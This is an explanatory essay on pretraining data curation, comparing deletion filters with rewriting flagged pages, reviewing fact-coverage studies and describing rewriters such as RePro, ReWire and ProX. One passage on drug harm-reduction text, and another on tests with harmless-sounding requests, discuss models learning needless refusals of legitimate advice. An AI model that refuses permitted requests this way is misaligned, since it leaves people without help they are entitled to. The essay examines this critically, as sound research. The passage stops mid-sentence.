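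In the follow-up study *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens each. The model trained on the rewritten pages and refusals from the start scored 12.7% on TriviaQA. Two models trained only on safe pages until 20% or 60% of the way through scored 10.0% and 5.8%, respectively, and a model trained only on safe pages throughout scored 6.0%.

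On these figures, rewriting from the start produced twice as many correct answers as deletion. But the model trained only on safe pages scored 34.6% in the first study and 6.0% in the second. The two studies describe very similar models and training data, so something else in the training or the test must have changed. In the second study, the models that started on rewritten text earlier were also trained on more of it, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effect of quantity.

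Neither result provides much evidence about rare facts, because general-knowledge questions mostly have answers that appear on many pages, including safe ones. Such questions are unlikely to cover a fact that appears only on a page the classifier flagged, as the details of the Duluth postcard might.

The follow-up mainly sought the safest point at which to introduce the rewritten text. With ordinary text generation, the safest models straight after pretraining were those that started at 20% or 60%, and the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After fine-tuning on math, starting at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, introducing the rewritten text from the beginning worked best. A late start gives rare facts that survive only in rewritten pages fewer chances to be learned.

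### What filters delete

How rewriting compares with deletion depends on what deletion would have removed, and there is good evidence that filters remove a lot of legitimate text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a widely used corpus whose makers had deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. This filter reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

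They also used a classifier trained on tweets to estimate which dialect each document was in. The word list had removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. Among identity terms, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to get a page deleted. In a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

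The dialect figures are less exact than they look. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of African American English read C4 documents that the same classifier had assigned to their dialect, and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The gap between 42% and 6.2% is too large to dismiss, but part of it involves pages that weren't written in the dialect.

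Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream White English. In FineWeb-Edu, they found 15,907 documents in African American English out of 1.8 billion, or 0.0009%, compared with about 0.03% in FineWeb, the larger collection that FineWeb-Edu comes from. Filtering had therefore removed most of this writing before Maini and colleagues scored any pages, and rewriting the remaining pages could not restore it.

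Toxicity classifiers can also flag harmless text by or about minorities, as Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) described in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. People who label text for toxicity are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also mentions minorities, so classifiers learn to treat such mentions as a warning sign. Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, rather than filtering a training corpus. They measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for the model to predict. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

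Quality filters score writing quality rather than harm, and they have their own biases. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, which favors pages resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web articles. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest (doubling local home values raised the average score by one percentage point), and the findings concern class and place more than minorities. In opinion pieces, using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about five points, which suggests the filter may also penalize personal testimony.

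Later work shows that the bias depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, traced mentions of named people through seven filters. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Two quality filters removed a larger share of the mentions of Western men than of Western women, and the stricter one removed 45% and 33% respectively.

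In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), the same word list flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates are high because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged. Two students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the flagged ones, for reasons such as their practical information, political viewpoints or first-person testimony. One flagged sentence described how doctors examine warts. The 88.5% figure is not an estimate of how often filters are wrong across the web, because there were only two readers and the sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed.

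### Many pages, one cautious voice

Rewriting can preserve legitimate content that this kind of deletion loses. In their experiment, Maini and colleagues added the rewritten pages to the safe ones, so the corpus still contained everything that deletion would have kept. If a filter wrongly flags a page about warts, deletion removes the page, while a rewrite probably still explains what warts are.

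But the rewriter works from the same kind of flags. If a classifier is too quick to flag pages about transgender people, the rewriter turns those pages into lessons in which an adult explains to a child why the subject is sensitive. A student model whose training data mostly presents a group this way may learn that the group is a delicate topic. Deletion would have left the model with fewer pages about the group, but the remaining pages would have been in their authors' own words.

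Suppose a nurse, a former user and a grieving father each write about heroin, and all three pages score 3. Deletion removes all three. Rewriting might keep the nurse's facts about withdrawal, the user's account of quitting and the date of the son's death. But the new narrators, a podcast host, a teacher and a parent, all sound alike, because random prompts vary the format much more than the attitude. The corpus covers the subject better than it would after deletion, but it still loses the original writers' three ways of talking about it.

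### Health advice, testimony, drug safety and slurs

Neither Maini and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues test what rewriting does to the kinds of legitimate text that safety rules are most likely to catch. However, the scoring instructions and prompts make some outcomes more likely than others.

Sexual-health advice would often score 3, for non-graphic sexual content, and be rewritten for middle-school children. The rewrite could preserve the basic facts about infection and contraception quite well, but it would probably lose frank advice for adults about particular practices. If the scorer rated detailed medical advice as potentially harmful, the page would score 4 and be replaced with a refusal.

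Testimony about atrocities is valuable because a particular person reports what happened at a particular place and time. The prompts call for keeping the main ideas, but several also call for removing or softening anything traumatic. The Duluth example suggests how that can affect names, numbers and dates. Rewriting would also turn a survivor's first-person account into a teacher's summary, which is weaker evidence.

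Harm-reduction advice covers how people who use drugs can avoid dying from them, for example by testing a batch or not using alone. It has to discuss an illegal activity in detail, which scores a 4 under the instructions. Rewriting such a page could be worse than deleting it. Deletion only keeps the student model from learning the advice from that page, while rewriting the page as a request and a refusal teaches the model to turn away someone who asks for the advice. Under the prompt, the assistant should suggest a constructive alternative where appropriate, and a good rewriter might put the safety advice there.

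Reclaimed slurs are words that members of a group have taken back and use among themselves. Dodge and colleagues point out that how offensive such a word is depends on who says it, and a web page often doesn't show who wrote it. If the scorer classifies the word as an attack, it will send the page to be turned into a refusal. If it classifies the use as friendly, it may still give the page a 3, and the rewriter will then probably drop the word. Either way, the student model loses the friendly use, as it would under deletion.

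Maini and colleagues came closest to testing such subjects when they gave their finished models 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. The model trained with rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons was at least as willing to help as the one trained on the original text, which suggests that this training didn't add needless refusals. But GPT-4o-mini graded the answers on whether they were relevant attempts to help, and it wasn't instructed to check whether they were correct.

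## A count of the facts that survive rewriting

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a count of the facts that rewriting loses. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Maini and colleagues published one for their own rewrites. Wang and colleagues listed the facts in English Wikipedia articles, rewrote the articles with the prompts from WRAP and Nemotron-CC, and found that a reader could no longer recover about a quarter of the facts exactly. But models trained on the rewritten articles answered factual questions about as well as models trained on the originals.

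### Listing the facts

A fact here is the smallest statement that someone can check against a particular place in the source. Most have a subject (the Strathmorrow ferry), a relation (the day it stopped running) and a value (14 March 1931). The value can also be a whole clause, such as a person's reason for training abroad.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available language model, extracted the facts using separate prompts for tables, lists, numbers and prose. It then discarded any fact that the source passage didn't support. Wang and colleagues checked the results on 500 articles and found that 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct and that the model had found 87.6% of the facts in the articles. In lists and tables it found 82.4%, compared with 48.7% for a single general prompt. Even a model whose only task is to list facts can therefore miss about half of those in lists and tables unless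 its prompts specifically cover them.

The 6.7 million articles yielded 312.7 million facts. Only 35% came from running prose, and the rest from tables, lists and numerical details. The median article has 18 facts but the mean is 47, because a few articles have very many. The extraction rules also count some entries more than once. For example, a row in a cast list gives one fact from actor to character and another from character to actor, so a rewrite that omits the row loses both.

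### A strict judge

Fact coverage is the share of facts stated in a source document that a reader can recover exactly from its rewritten versions. To measure it, Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a judge. They gave it a list of facts from an article and all the text that a method had produced from that article. The prompt told it to count a fact as covered only if the exact value was present and clearly belonged to the right subject. Rounded numbers, full dates cut to the year, specific awards replaced by their general category and doubtful cases all counted as losses.

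The rewritten ferry page would score poorly on this test. It keeps two of the three ferry keepers, Baird and Reid, but omits the third and the closing date, so it covers 50% of those four facts.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 96. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be from about 90% to 98%. That level of agreement is high enough to support a 15- or 20-point gap between two methods, but a four-point gap is less secure.

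The judge received every version of an article at once, so a fact counted as covered if it survived in the output of any of WRAP's four prompts or Nemotron-CC's five. A developer who makes only one rewrite of each page would probably get lower coverage than these figures.

### Crowded articles lose the most

Wang and colleagues propose atomic-fact-conditioned synthesis (AFCS), which gives the rewriter a specific fact and its surrounding text and requires it to express that fact, rather than letting it choose what to mention. The rewriter produces summaries, paraphrases, continuations of a passage, and questions whose answer is the fact's value.

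| Share of facts covered | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts | 73.0% | 77.0% | 85.1% |
| Articles with 1–19 facts | 82.2% | 83.5% | 90.3% |
| Articles with 20–99 facts | 82.6% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Articles with 100 or more facts | 61.2% | 66.5% | 82.5% |
| Facts in lists and tables | 72.9% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| Secondary entities | 73.4% | 79.9% | 83.6% |
| Exact dates | 72.5% | 78.1% | 80.8% |

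Wang and colleagues read 200 of the facts that ordinary rewriting had lost. As on the ferry page, these repeatedly included people, organizations and places that an article mentions only in passing, entries in lists and tables, and exact dates. For example, a rewriter might write a question about an award in general and leave out who won it each year.

The coverage figures suggest that rewriters don't lose facts from lists, tables and numbers more often than other facts. WRAP's coverage of all three kinds is within half a point of its overall average, and Nemotron-CC's is slightly above its average. Reading only the lost facts can't show whether rewriters lose these kinds more often, because most of the extracted facts were of these kinds.

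The number of facts in an article makes a much bigger difference. Coverage is about the same for articles with 5 facts and articles with 50, but in articles with at least 100 it drops by about 21 points for WRAP and 18 for Nemotron-CC, probably because the output doesn't have room for them all. This is a different problem from a tendency to keep familiar facts and drop obscure ones, and the count doesn't show whether the missing facts are the obscure ones.

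Wang and colleagues seem to have scored the methods on different mixes of articles, so the rows for each size of article are more reliable than the overall row. WRAP's overall average fits its averages for the three sizes only if about 44% of its test facts came from the most crowded articles. For AFCS, that share must have been at least 59%. They also repeated the count on articles made up entirely of prose, to check that tables weren't causing the pattern. But the published prose-only figures for WRAP and Nemotron-CC match the figures for all articles to the decimal, which is very unlikely in a real recount.

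The test also favors AFCS, because AFCS writes from extracted facts and the judge checks for facts in the same format. If the test facts came from the same extractor, anything the extractor missed would not count against AFCS.

### What the trained models knew

Wang and colleagues then trained student models on the rewritten text. They took a partly trained version of OLMo-3-7B and continued its training on 20 billion tokens from one of the three methods. They did the same with a 32-billion-parameter model.

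Their best evidence on rare knowledge comes from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022). Mallen and colleagues sampled 16 kinds of facts from the public database Wikidata, such as who directed a film or wrote a book, turned them into questions, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Page views are a reasonable stand-in for how familiar a subject is to language models. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probabilities that 22 models assign to the subjects' names and found an average correlation of 0.70.

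| Monthly page views | Questions | Starting model | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B model** | | | | | |
| 0–100 | 1,399 | 25.1% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 38.2% |
| 100–1,000 | 5,791 | 11.6% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 20.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 4,259 | 19.6% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 26.1% |
| Over 10,000 | 2,807 | 50.6% | 48.7% | 51.1% | 49.9% |
| **32B model** | | | | | |
| 0–100 | 1,399 | 28.6% | 32.6% | 34.2% | 40.3% |
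| 100–1,000 | 5,791 | 16.0% | 19.0% | 19.6% | 26.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 4,259 | 29.0% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| Over 10,000 | 2,807 | 56.7% | 59.1% | 59.3% | 58.1% |

Ordinary rewriting did not lower the models' accuracy on obscure subjects. At 7B, both WRAP and Nemotron-CC raised accuracy on the least-viewed subjects from 25.1% to 32.5%, while accuracy on the most popular ones barely changed.

But both methods gained less from the articles than was possible. At 7B, their gain was a little over half of AFCS's for the least-viewed subjects and about a third for subjects with 100 to 1,000 views.

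Oddly, the models did better on the least-viewed subjects than on the next group up. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models can guess some answers without knowing the fact, for example by inferring a person's nationality from their name. If the least-viewed group has more such questions, part of its high score comes from guessing, and part of the gain from training may be better guessing.

PopQA also tests only one sort of rare knowledge, basic facts about obscure subjects. An article about a little-known film, for example, will usually name the director in its first line, where a rewriter is likely to keep the name. A question about Ishbel Munro would instead test a minor detail on a page about something else. Rewriting could lose many such details without lowering a PopQA score.

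The starting model, like every mainstream language model, had almost certainly been trained on Wikipedia already. The experiment therefore shows what happens when rewritten articles supplement earlier training on the originals, not what a model would learn from the rewrites alone.

### Training on the original articles instead

Near the end of their paper, Wang and colleagues report results from training the same two models on the original articles. Comparing against these results is a better way to judge whether rewriting loses knowledge than comparing against the starting model, because almost any further training on Wikipedia should help. SimpleQA, one of the other tests in the table, consists of short factual questions that are hard for models, and SimpleQA Verified is a more carefully checked set of 1,000 questions. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

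| Accuracy | Starting model | Original articles | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B model** | | | | | |
| SimpleQA | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 4.0% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| PopQA | 23.1% | 25.2% | 25.7% | 26.4% | 29.8% |
| HotpotQA | 27.8% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 27.4% | 29.8% |
| **32B model** | | | | | |
| SimpleQA | 5.9% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
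| SimpleQA Verified | 5.8% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 9.1% |
| PopQA | 29.2% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% | 37.2% |
| HotpotQA | 34.5% | 35.3% | 35.1% | 34.6% | 35.4% |

Models trained on ordinary rewrites scored about the same as models trained on the original articles, slightly better on PopQA and slightly worse on HotpotQA. With about 14,000 questions, chance can shift a PopQA score by around 0.4 points, so Nemotron-CC's lead there is probably real, but WRAP's could be chance. The original articles' lead on SimpleQA Verified at 7B is about seven questions out of 1,000, and it nearly disappears at 32B.

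In the study's most important result on whether rewriting erases knowledge, the models learned about as much from a corpus missing a quarter of its facts as from the complete one. AFCS, which also rewrites, outperformed the original articles on every test, though by only 0.1 points on HotpotQA at 32B.

Training on the original articles added about 310 correct answers on PopQA. Training on WRAP's rewrites added about 380, including roughly 100 about the least-viewed subjects. Wang and colleagues don't break down the results for the originals by page views, so the control doesn't show whether the originals added more or fewer correct answers about those subjects than the rewrites did.

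The control also shows how little these models learn from complete text. The Wikipedia articles contain the answers to 555 of the 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions, but after training on those articles, the 7B model answered about 49 questions correctly. It missed more than nine-tenths of the available answers.

### Why less complete text can teach as much

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that got no better at applying a new fact after eight times as much training on one repeated statement. Varied restatements and recall questions worked better. Rewriting supplies this kind of variety for every fact it keeps, which can make up for the facts it drops.

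Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes a test of rewriting on Wikipedia text. Training on the original text for ten passes gave 23.8% accuracy on SimpleQA, and ten passes over a single rewrite gave 27.4%. One pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.9%. Variety can explain the gain from one rewrite to ten, but not the larger gain from the original to a single rewrite, since both were repeated ten times. The rewritten wording may have been easier to learn from.

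Another possibility is that the rewriter added facts from its own training that weren't on the page. *RePro* (2025), a study of a rewriter trained to be faithful, argues this about the question-and-answer text in Nemotron-CC. This is more likely for famous subjects than obscure ones, so it doesn't easily explain the gains on PopQA's least-viewed subjects.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, tested directly whether coverage explains learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 SimpleQA questions. Repeating the articles raised its accuracy from 7% to 16%. Paraphrases raised it to 26%, and generated questions and answers raised it to 48%. Active Reading gave the best result, 66%. In this method, a model devises its own ways to study each document, such as building a timeline or linking a new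 fact to related ones.

Lin and colleagues then took 100 of the questions and checked whether the generated texts contained the answers. With about 75 generated passages per article, every method's text contained most of them. The question-and-answer text had the highest coverage, even though the model learned much less from it than from Active Reading. Lin and colleagues think the difference in learning came from the variety of the text. Their result also suggests that coverage rises with the number of rewrites per page, and four or five rewrites are far fewer than 75. Their check was more lenient than Wang and colleagues' count, though, because it covered only one benchmark question at a time and not every row of every table.

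In Wang and colleagues' experiments, too, covering more facts did not always lead to higher benchmark scores. When they gave the rewriter chunks of an article instead of individual facts, the resulting text covered 70.9% of list and table facts, compared with 78.8% for Nemotron-CC. Yet on all four benchmarks, the 7B model trained on the chunk-based text did better than the one trained on Nemotron-CC.

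Coverage still matters when other things are equal. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the 7B model only on AFCS questions and answers, then discarded half the facts and gave the rest more questions to keep the amount of training the same. PopQA accuracy fell from 27.0% to 24.8%, erasing more than half of the model's gain over its starting point. On SimpleQA, about a third of the gain disappeared.

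Variety may also help less in full-scale pretraining. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) finds that the benefit of paraphrasing depends on the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update. Repeating the original text helps for about 20 exposures before the model overfits and its performance collapses. Paraphrasing prevents the collapse, but so do large batches, because they mix in more unrelated text. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. One with a batch size of 96 found that paraphrasing improved fact learning, while another with a batch size of 2,048 found that it made fact learning worse. If variety stops helping at large batch sizes, rewriting would have less benefit to offset the facts it loses.

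Easier learning is a drawback when the information is private. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorization, includes some trained on biographies and others trained on paraphrases of the same biographies. Given only a person's name, an attacker could extract personal details more accurately from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the paraphrases. A sanitizer that rewords a private detail without removing it could therefore make the detail easier to extract.

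### Facts that appear on several pages

Coverage within one document overstates the loss for a whole corpus, because many facts appear in more than one place. If each document keeps a fact with probability *r*, independently of the others, then all *k* documents that contain the fact lose it with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The fact therefore survives somewhere with probability

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

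At WRAP's overall coverage, *r* is 0.73, so a fact found in one document has a 73% chance of surviving. With two documents the chance is 93%, and with five it is 99.9%. On this calculation, rewriting is very unlikely to erase a fact that appears in more than a handful of documents, and nearly all the lost facts are rare ones.

The true figures are lower because omissions are partly systematic. Suppose that 60% of facts are easy to keep, with a survival rate of 0.95 per document, and the other 40% are awkward table entries with a rate of 0.40. The average is still 0.73, but extra copies help less, because a fact that one rewrite drops is probably an awkward table entry and likely to be dropped again. In the extreme case, the rewriter always drops the same 27% of facts, and extra copies don't help at all.

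| Documents containing the fact | Every fact has *r* = 0.73 | 60% have *r* = 0.95, 40% have *r* = 0.40 | The same 27% always disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 92.7% | 85.5% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 91.4% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 96.9% | 73.0% |

WRAP's 73% coverage figure combines four versions of each passage. If the four had dropped facts independently, each would have kept only about 28% of them, since 1 − 0.72<sup>4</sup> is about 0.73. That is implausibly low for a paraphrase of a short passage, so the four versions probably tended to omit the same facts.

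Using a different rewriter may not help much. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how 13 models choose what to include in summaries of 10 to 200 words. Agreement between repeated runs of the same model was about 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models from the same family didn't consistently agree more with each other than with models from other families. The models' choices only weakly matched human experts' views of what was important.

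That study also has some reassuring evidence about rare content, because summaries of medical trials kept mentioning adverse effects even though only 26% of the source abstracts discussed them. A model can treat a topic as important on the page where it appears even if the topic is rare in the corpus. A fact can also be minor on one page and central on another, so a model that drops Ishbel Munro from a list of ferry keepers would probably keep her in her own obituary. Facts repeated in different kinds of document are therefore more likely to survive rewriting than facts repeated in the same table on five websites.

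A fact can also survive rewriting but appear too rarely for a model to learn it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. On that trend, losing 27% of a fact's mentions would lower accuracy by about 1.4 points, even if many mentions remained. Extra versions of the surviving mentions could cancel out the loss.

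Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every relevant document for some questions and retrained a smaller model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, which the original model had mostly failed too. Ordinary training would therefore often have failed to teach the model the facts that rewriting is most likely to erase.

Better teaching methods make the loss more serious. Lin and colleagues applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens of study material. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, up from 7.3% before the training and above the 17.1% scored by a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. A developer could use a similar method to teach a model Munro's name, but only if the name is still in the corpus or someone kept the original page.

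### Beyond English Wikipedia

Wang and colleagues tested only English Wikipedia, whose articles are already tidy and written in a style that rewriting models imitate well. A model has much more to change in a forum post or a personal account, and it can remove facts as it changes the style.

In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), language models rewrote patients' accounts of their illnesses before answering questions about them. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts from accounts in an unmarked style, but only 84% and 81% from accounts in two distinctive voices. Rewriting also shortened the distinctive accounts by a third or more, so condensing may explain part of the difference.

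About a third of the rewrites of the distinctive accounts also added an age for a patient who hadn't mentioned one, and half of these ages were wrong by eight years or more. Wang and colleagues' coverage score could not detect such errors because the judge only checks whether facts from the source are still there.

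## A rewriter trained to stay close to its source

Most of the rewriters described so far worked from prompts alone, so the losses might come from prompting rather than from rewriting itself. Wang and colleagues reduced the losses by giving the rewriter one fact at a time. In *RePro*, Zichun Yu and Chenyan Xiong of Carnegie Mellon University instead trained a 4-billion-parameter model to improve web pages while staying faithful to them. It omitted far fewer of the pages' main points than prompted models did.

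### One reward for quality and three for faithfulness

Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, an openly available model, on about 41,000 web pages. The model wrote eight versions of each page, and each version received a score. Training then made the model more likely to produce versions like those that scored above the average for the eight. A small penalty discouraged the model from becoming very different from the original Qwen3-4B.

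The score is the sum of four rewards.

| Reward | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Rating from 1 to 5 by DataMan, a small model that scores training text | 3 × (rating of the rewrite − rating of the original) |
| Meaning | BERTScore between the original and the rewrite | 1 if it is at least 0.65, otherwise 0 |
| Structure | Whether a language model finds the same formatting in both | 1 if yes, otherwise 0 |
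| Length | Length of the rewrite | 1 if it is at most 1.25 times the original's, otherwise 0 |

Returning a page unchanged scores 3. A rewrite scores 6 if it raises the page's rating from 3 to 4 and passes all three faithfulness tests, or if it raises the rating from 3 to 5 and fails all three. A larger gain in quality can therefore offset failing the faithfulness tests.

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model converts every token in both texts into an embedding that reflects its context. The software then finds the closest match in the rewrite for each token of the original and averages the similarities. The usual version also matches each token of the rewrite to the original and combines the two averages. Because the comparison uses meaning and not spelling, "small" counts as a good match for "wee".

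This means BERTScore can easily miss small omissions. Suppose the ferry page has 300 tokens, 10 of them in the line naming Ishbel Munro. If the rewrite drops that line, and its 10 tokens have matches of only 0.50 elsewhere in the rewrite while the other 290 have matches of 0.80, the average falls from 0.80 to 0.79. That is still well above 0.65, so the rewriter isn't penalized for dropping Munro. The length reward doesn't penalize the omission either, since it has an upper limit but no lower one.

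Dialect has even less protection, because a rewriter can turn "wisnae" into "was not" and pass all three faithfulness tests. DataMan's criteria include professionalism and "structural standardization", so the change would probably also raise the text's quality rating.

The prompt does more to preserve minor facts than the rewards do. It includes an instruction to keep anything related to the topic, "even tangentially", and specifically mentions factual details, technical terms and examples.

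### Far fewer omissions

Yu and Xiong checked how much of each page survived by sorting its key points, or main statements, into those the rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the key points.

They compared RePro with WRAP's Wikipedia prompt and with ReWire, a method for improving low-quality pages that Nguyen, Li and colleagues introduced in *Recycling the Web* (2025). RePro's omission rate was up to 92% lower, so the worse of the two prompted methods omitted about 12 times as many key points.

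This is the best evidence that rewriting doesn't have to lose as much as prompted rewriters do. RePro still generates every word, and it uses a smaller model than either of the others. It also used less compute. Training the 4-billion-parameter model and rewriting 72 billion tokens took 1,728 hours on an NVIDIA H100 chip, compared with 2,095 for WRAP and 63,360 for ReWire.

But the 95% isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 73% for WRAP, because a key point is much coarser than the facts they counted. On a page about the end of a ferry service, the key points might be that the ferry existed, that it closed in 1931 and that local people had mixed feelings about it. A rewrite could support all three without mentioning Ishbel Munro.

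The rewriters in this comparison differ in their prompts as well as their training. WRAP's prompt includes no instruction to keep the facts, while ReWire's explicitly invites changes. Looking at what Qwen3-4B did before any training helps separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt.

### The same model without the training

Yu and Xiong examined 30,000 texts from their web data alongside several rewritten versions. Without training, Qwen3-4B tended to produce shorter, summary-like text and to turn Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists, into plain text. Its average BERTScore was 0.69, compared with 0.75 for RePro.

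These changes happened even though the prompt told the model to keep the facts, structure and depth of the original, so careful prompting was not enough for a model of this size. Loosening the sampling settings made little difference to benchmark scores, but those scores would hardly change even if a few rare words returned.

Losing Markdown can affect rare facts as well as appearance, because lists and tables contain so many of these facts. A rewriter can turn a list into a paragraph without dropping any entries, but a missing entry is harder to notice in a paragraph.

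Each faithfulness reward seems to have had its intended effect. Without the meaning reward, the average BERTScore fell to 0.56. Without the structure reward, the rewriter added Markdown to pages that had none, and without the length reward, it wrote much longer text that could contain extraneous material. With all the rewards, the rewritten texts came closest to the originals in formatting and length.

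When Yu and Xiong removed all three faithfulness rewards and trained the rewriter only on DataMan's quality rating, the ratings climbed quickly, but the rewrites moved further from their sources in meaning, structure and length. With all four rewards, the share of texts with the top rating still rose from 20% in the originals to 60%, compared with 25% for plain prompting.

### A larger model that improves the page

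ReWire does nearly the opposite. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to recover pages that quality filters discard, so they used Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, and encouraged it to draw on its own knowledge. The prompt presents the web page as a draft by an AI assistant. It instructs the model to work out the page's purpose, plan a better version as an expert would, and write it. The new version should be at least as long as the draft and use the draft's details "whenever they are useful".

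That last phrase leaves the selection to the model. Nguyen and colleagues found that most rewrites kept much of the original meaning but that some changed the content significantly. The big changes tended to be on pages with very little information, or with a lot of loosely related information, such as product listings. A product listing can be full of arbitrary facts that appear nowhere else. If a page listing forty discontinued tractor parts were rewritten as an essay about tractor maintenance, many of those facts would be lost.

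One printed example starts with computer-generated nonsense that repeats the phrase "insert excel into onenote". The rewriter turned it into a tidy guide to inserting Excel spreadsheets into OneNote. The rewrite lost no legitimate content, but almost everything in the guide came from the rewriter.

To measure variety, Nguyen and colleagues counted the distinct pairs of neighboring words in samples of each kind of text. This suits rare content better than Jiang and colleagues' average overlap between posts, because a pair that occurs once adds as much to the count as one that occurs a thousand times. Original web text had the most distinct pairs, whether the samples had equal numbers of documents or tokens. With equal numbers of tokens, ReWire was a close second, slightly ahead of three formats from Nemotron-CC. The original sample contained only pages that had passed a strict quality filter,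 so garbled text probably doesn't explain its lead.

ReWire's second place is harder to interpret because a rewriter that adds new material also adds new word pairs, so the count can stay high while the source's rare phrases disappear. To tell whether this happened, one would have to count how many of the original pairs survive.

### Gallipoli, six ways

Yu and Xiong print several rewrites of one short page, a bulleted list of five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915. One fact gives the number of deaths for each of five nationalities.

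| Rewriter | The five death tolls | Bulleted list | Material added or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | All present, but as "casualties" | Kept | Very little else |
| RePro | All present, but as "casualties" | Lost | Says that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances" |
| Trained without faithfulness rewards | All present | Lost | A wrong start date, May 19, and several paragraphs of background |
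| Trained to please a web-text classifier | All missing | Lost | Describes the facts in an academic tone instead of stating them |
| WRAP | All present | Lost | Calls the campaign a symbol of bravery and sacrifice |
| ReWire | All present | Lost | The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, named battles, Churchill's resignation |

Yu and Xiong say their rewrite keeps strictly to the original's content and structure, but the untrained model did slightly better on this page. Both models also changed "deaths" to "casualties", a mistake the key-point count could easily miss. Military casualties normally include the wounded, so the change turns a correct figure into one that is much too low. One page can't outweigh averages over thousands, but it shows that a rewrite can keep every number and still get a fact wrong.

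The additions in the ReWire version are mostly true because a 70-billion-parameter model has a lot of information about Gallipoli. It has none about the Strathmorrow ferry, so to produce an "improved" page of at least the same length, it would have to fill the gaps with what is usually true of ferries. A student model could not distinguish these guesses from the facts. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of hallucination and suggest that future work check whether rewrites are true. Adding ReWire text raised their 7-billion-parameter model's average on general-knowledge tests from 0.513 to 0.543, but such tests mostly cover information the rewriter would already have.

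### Editing instead of rewriting

A developer can prevent most additions by not letting the model write any prose. In ProX, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Programming Every Example* (2024), a small model reads a document and writes a short program to edit it. The program first keeps or drops the whole document. If it keeps the document, it can delete lines, replace one string of characters with a cleaner one, or leave the text alone. Ordinary software then carries out the edits. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that writing these programs takes much less ability than rewriting the text, because the model only has to recognize things like menus, advertisements and stray links.

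The small model learns from programs written by a larger one. According to Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RefineX*, those programs are often faulty because the larger model has to decide what to change and express the change as code at the same time. Their alternative has four steps:

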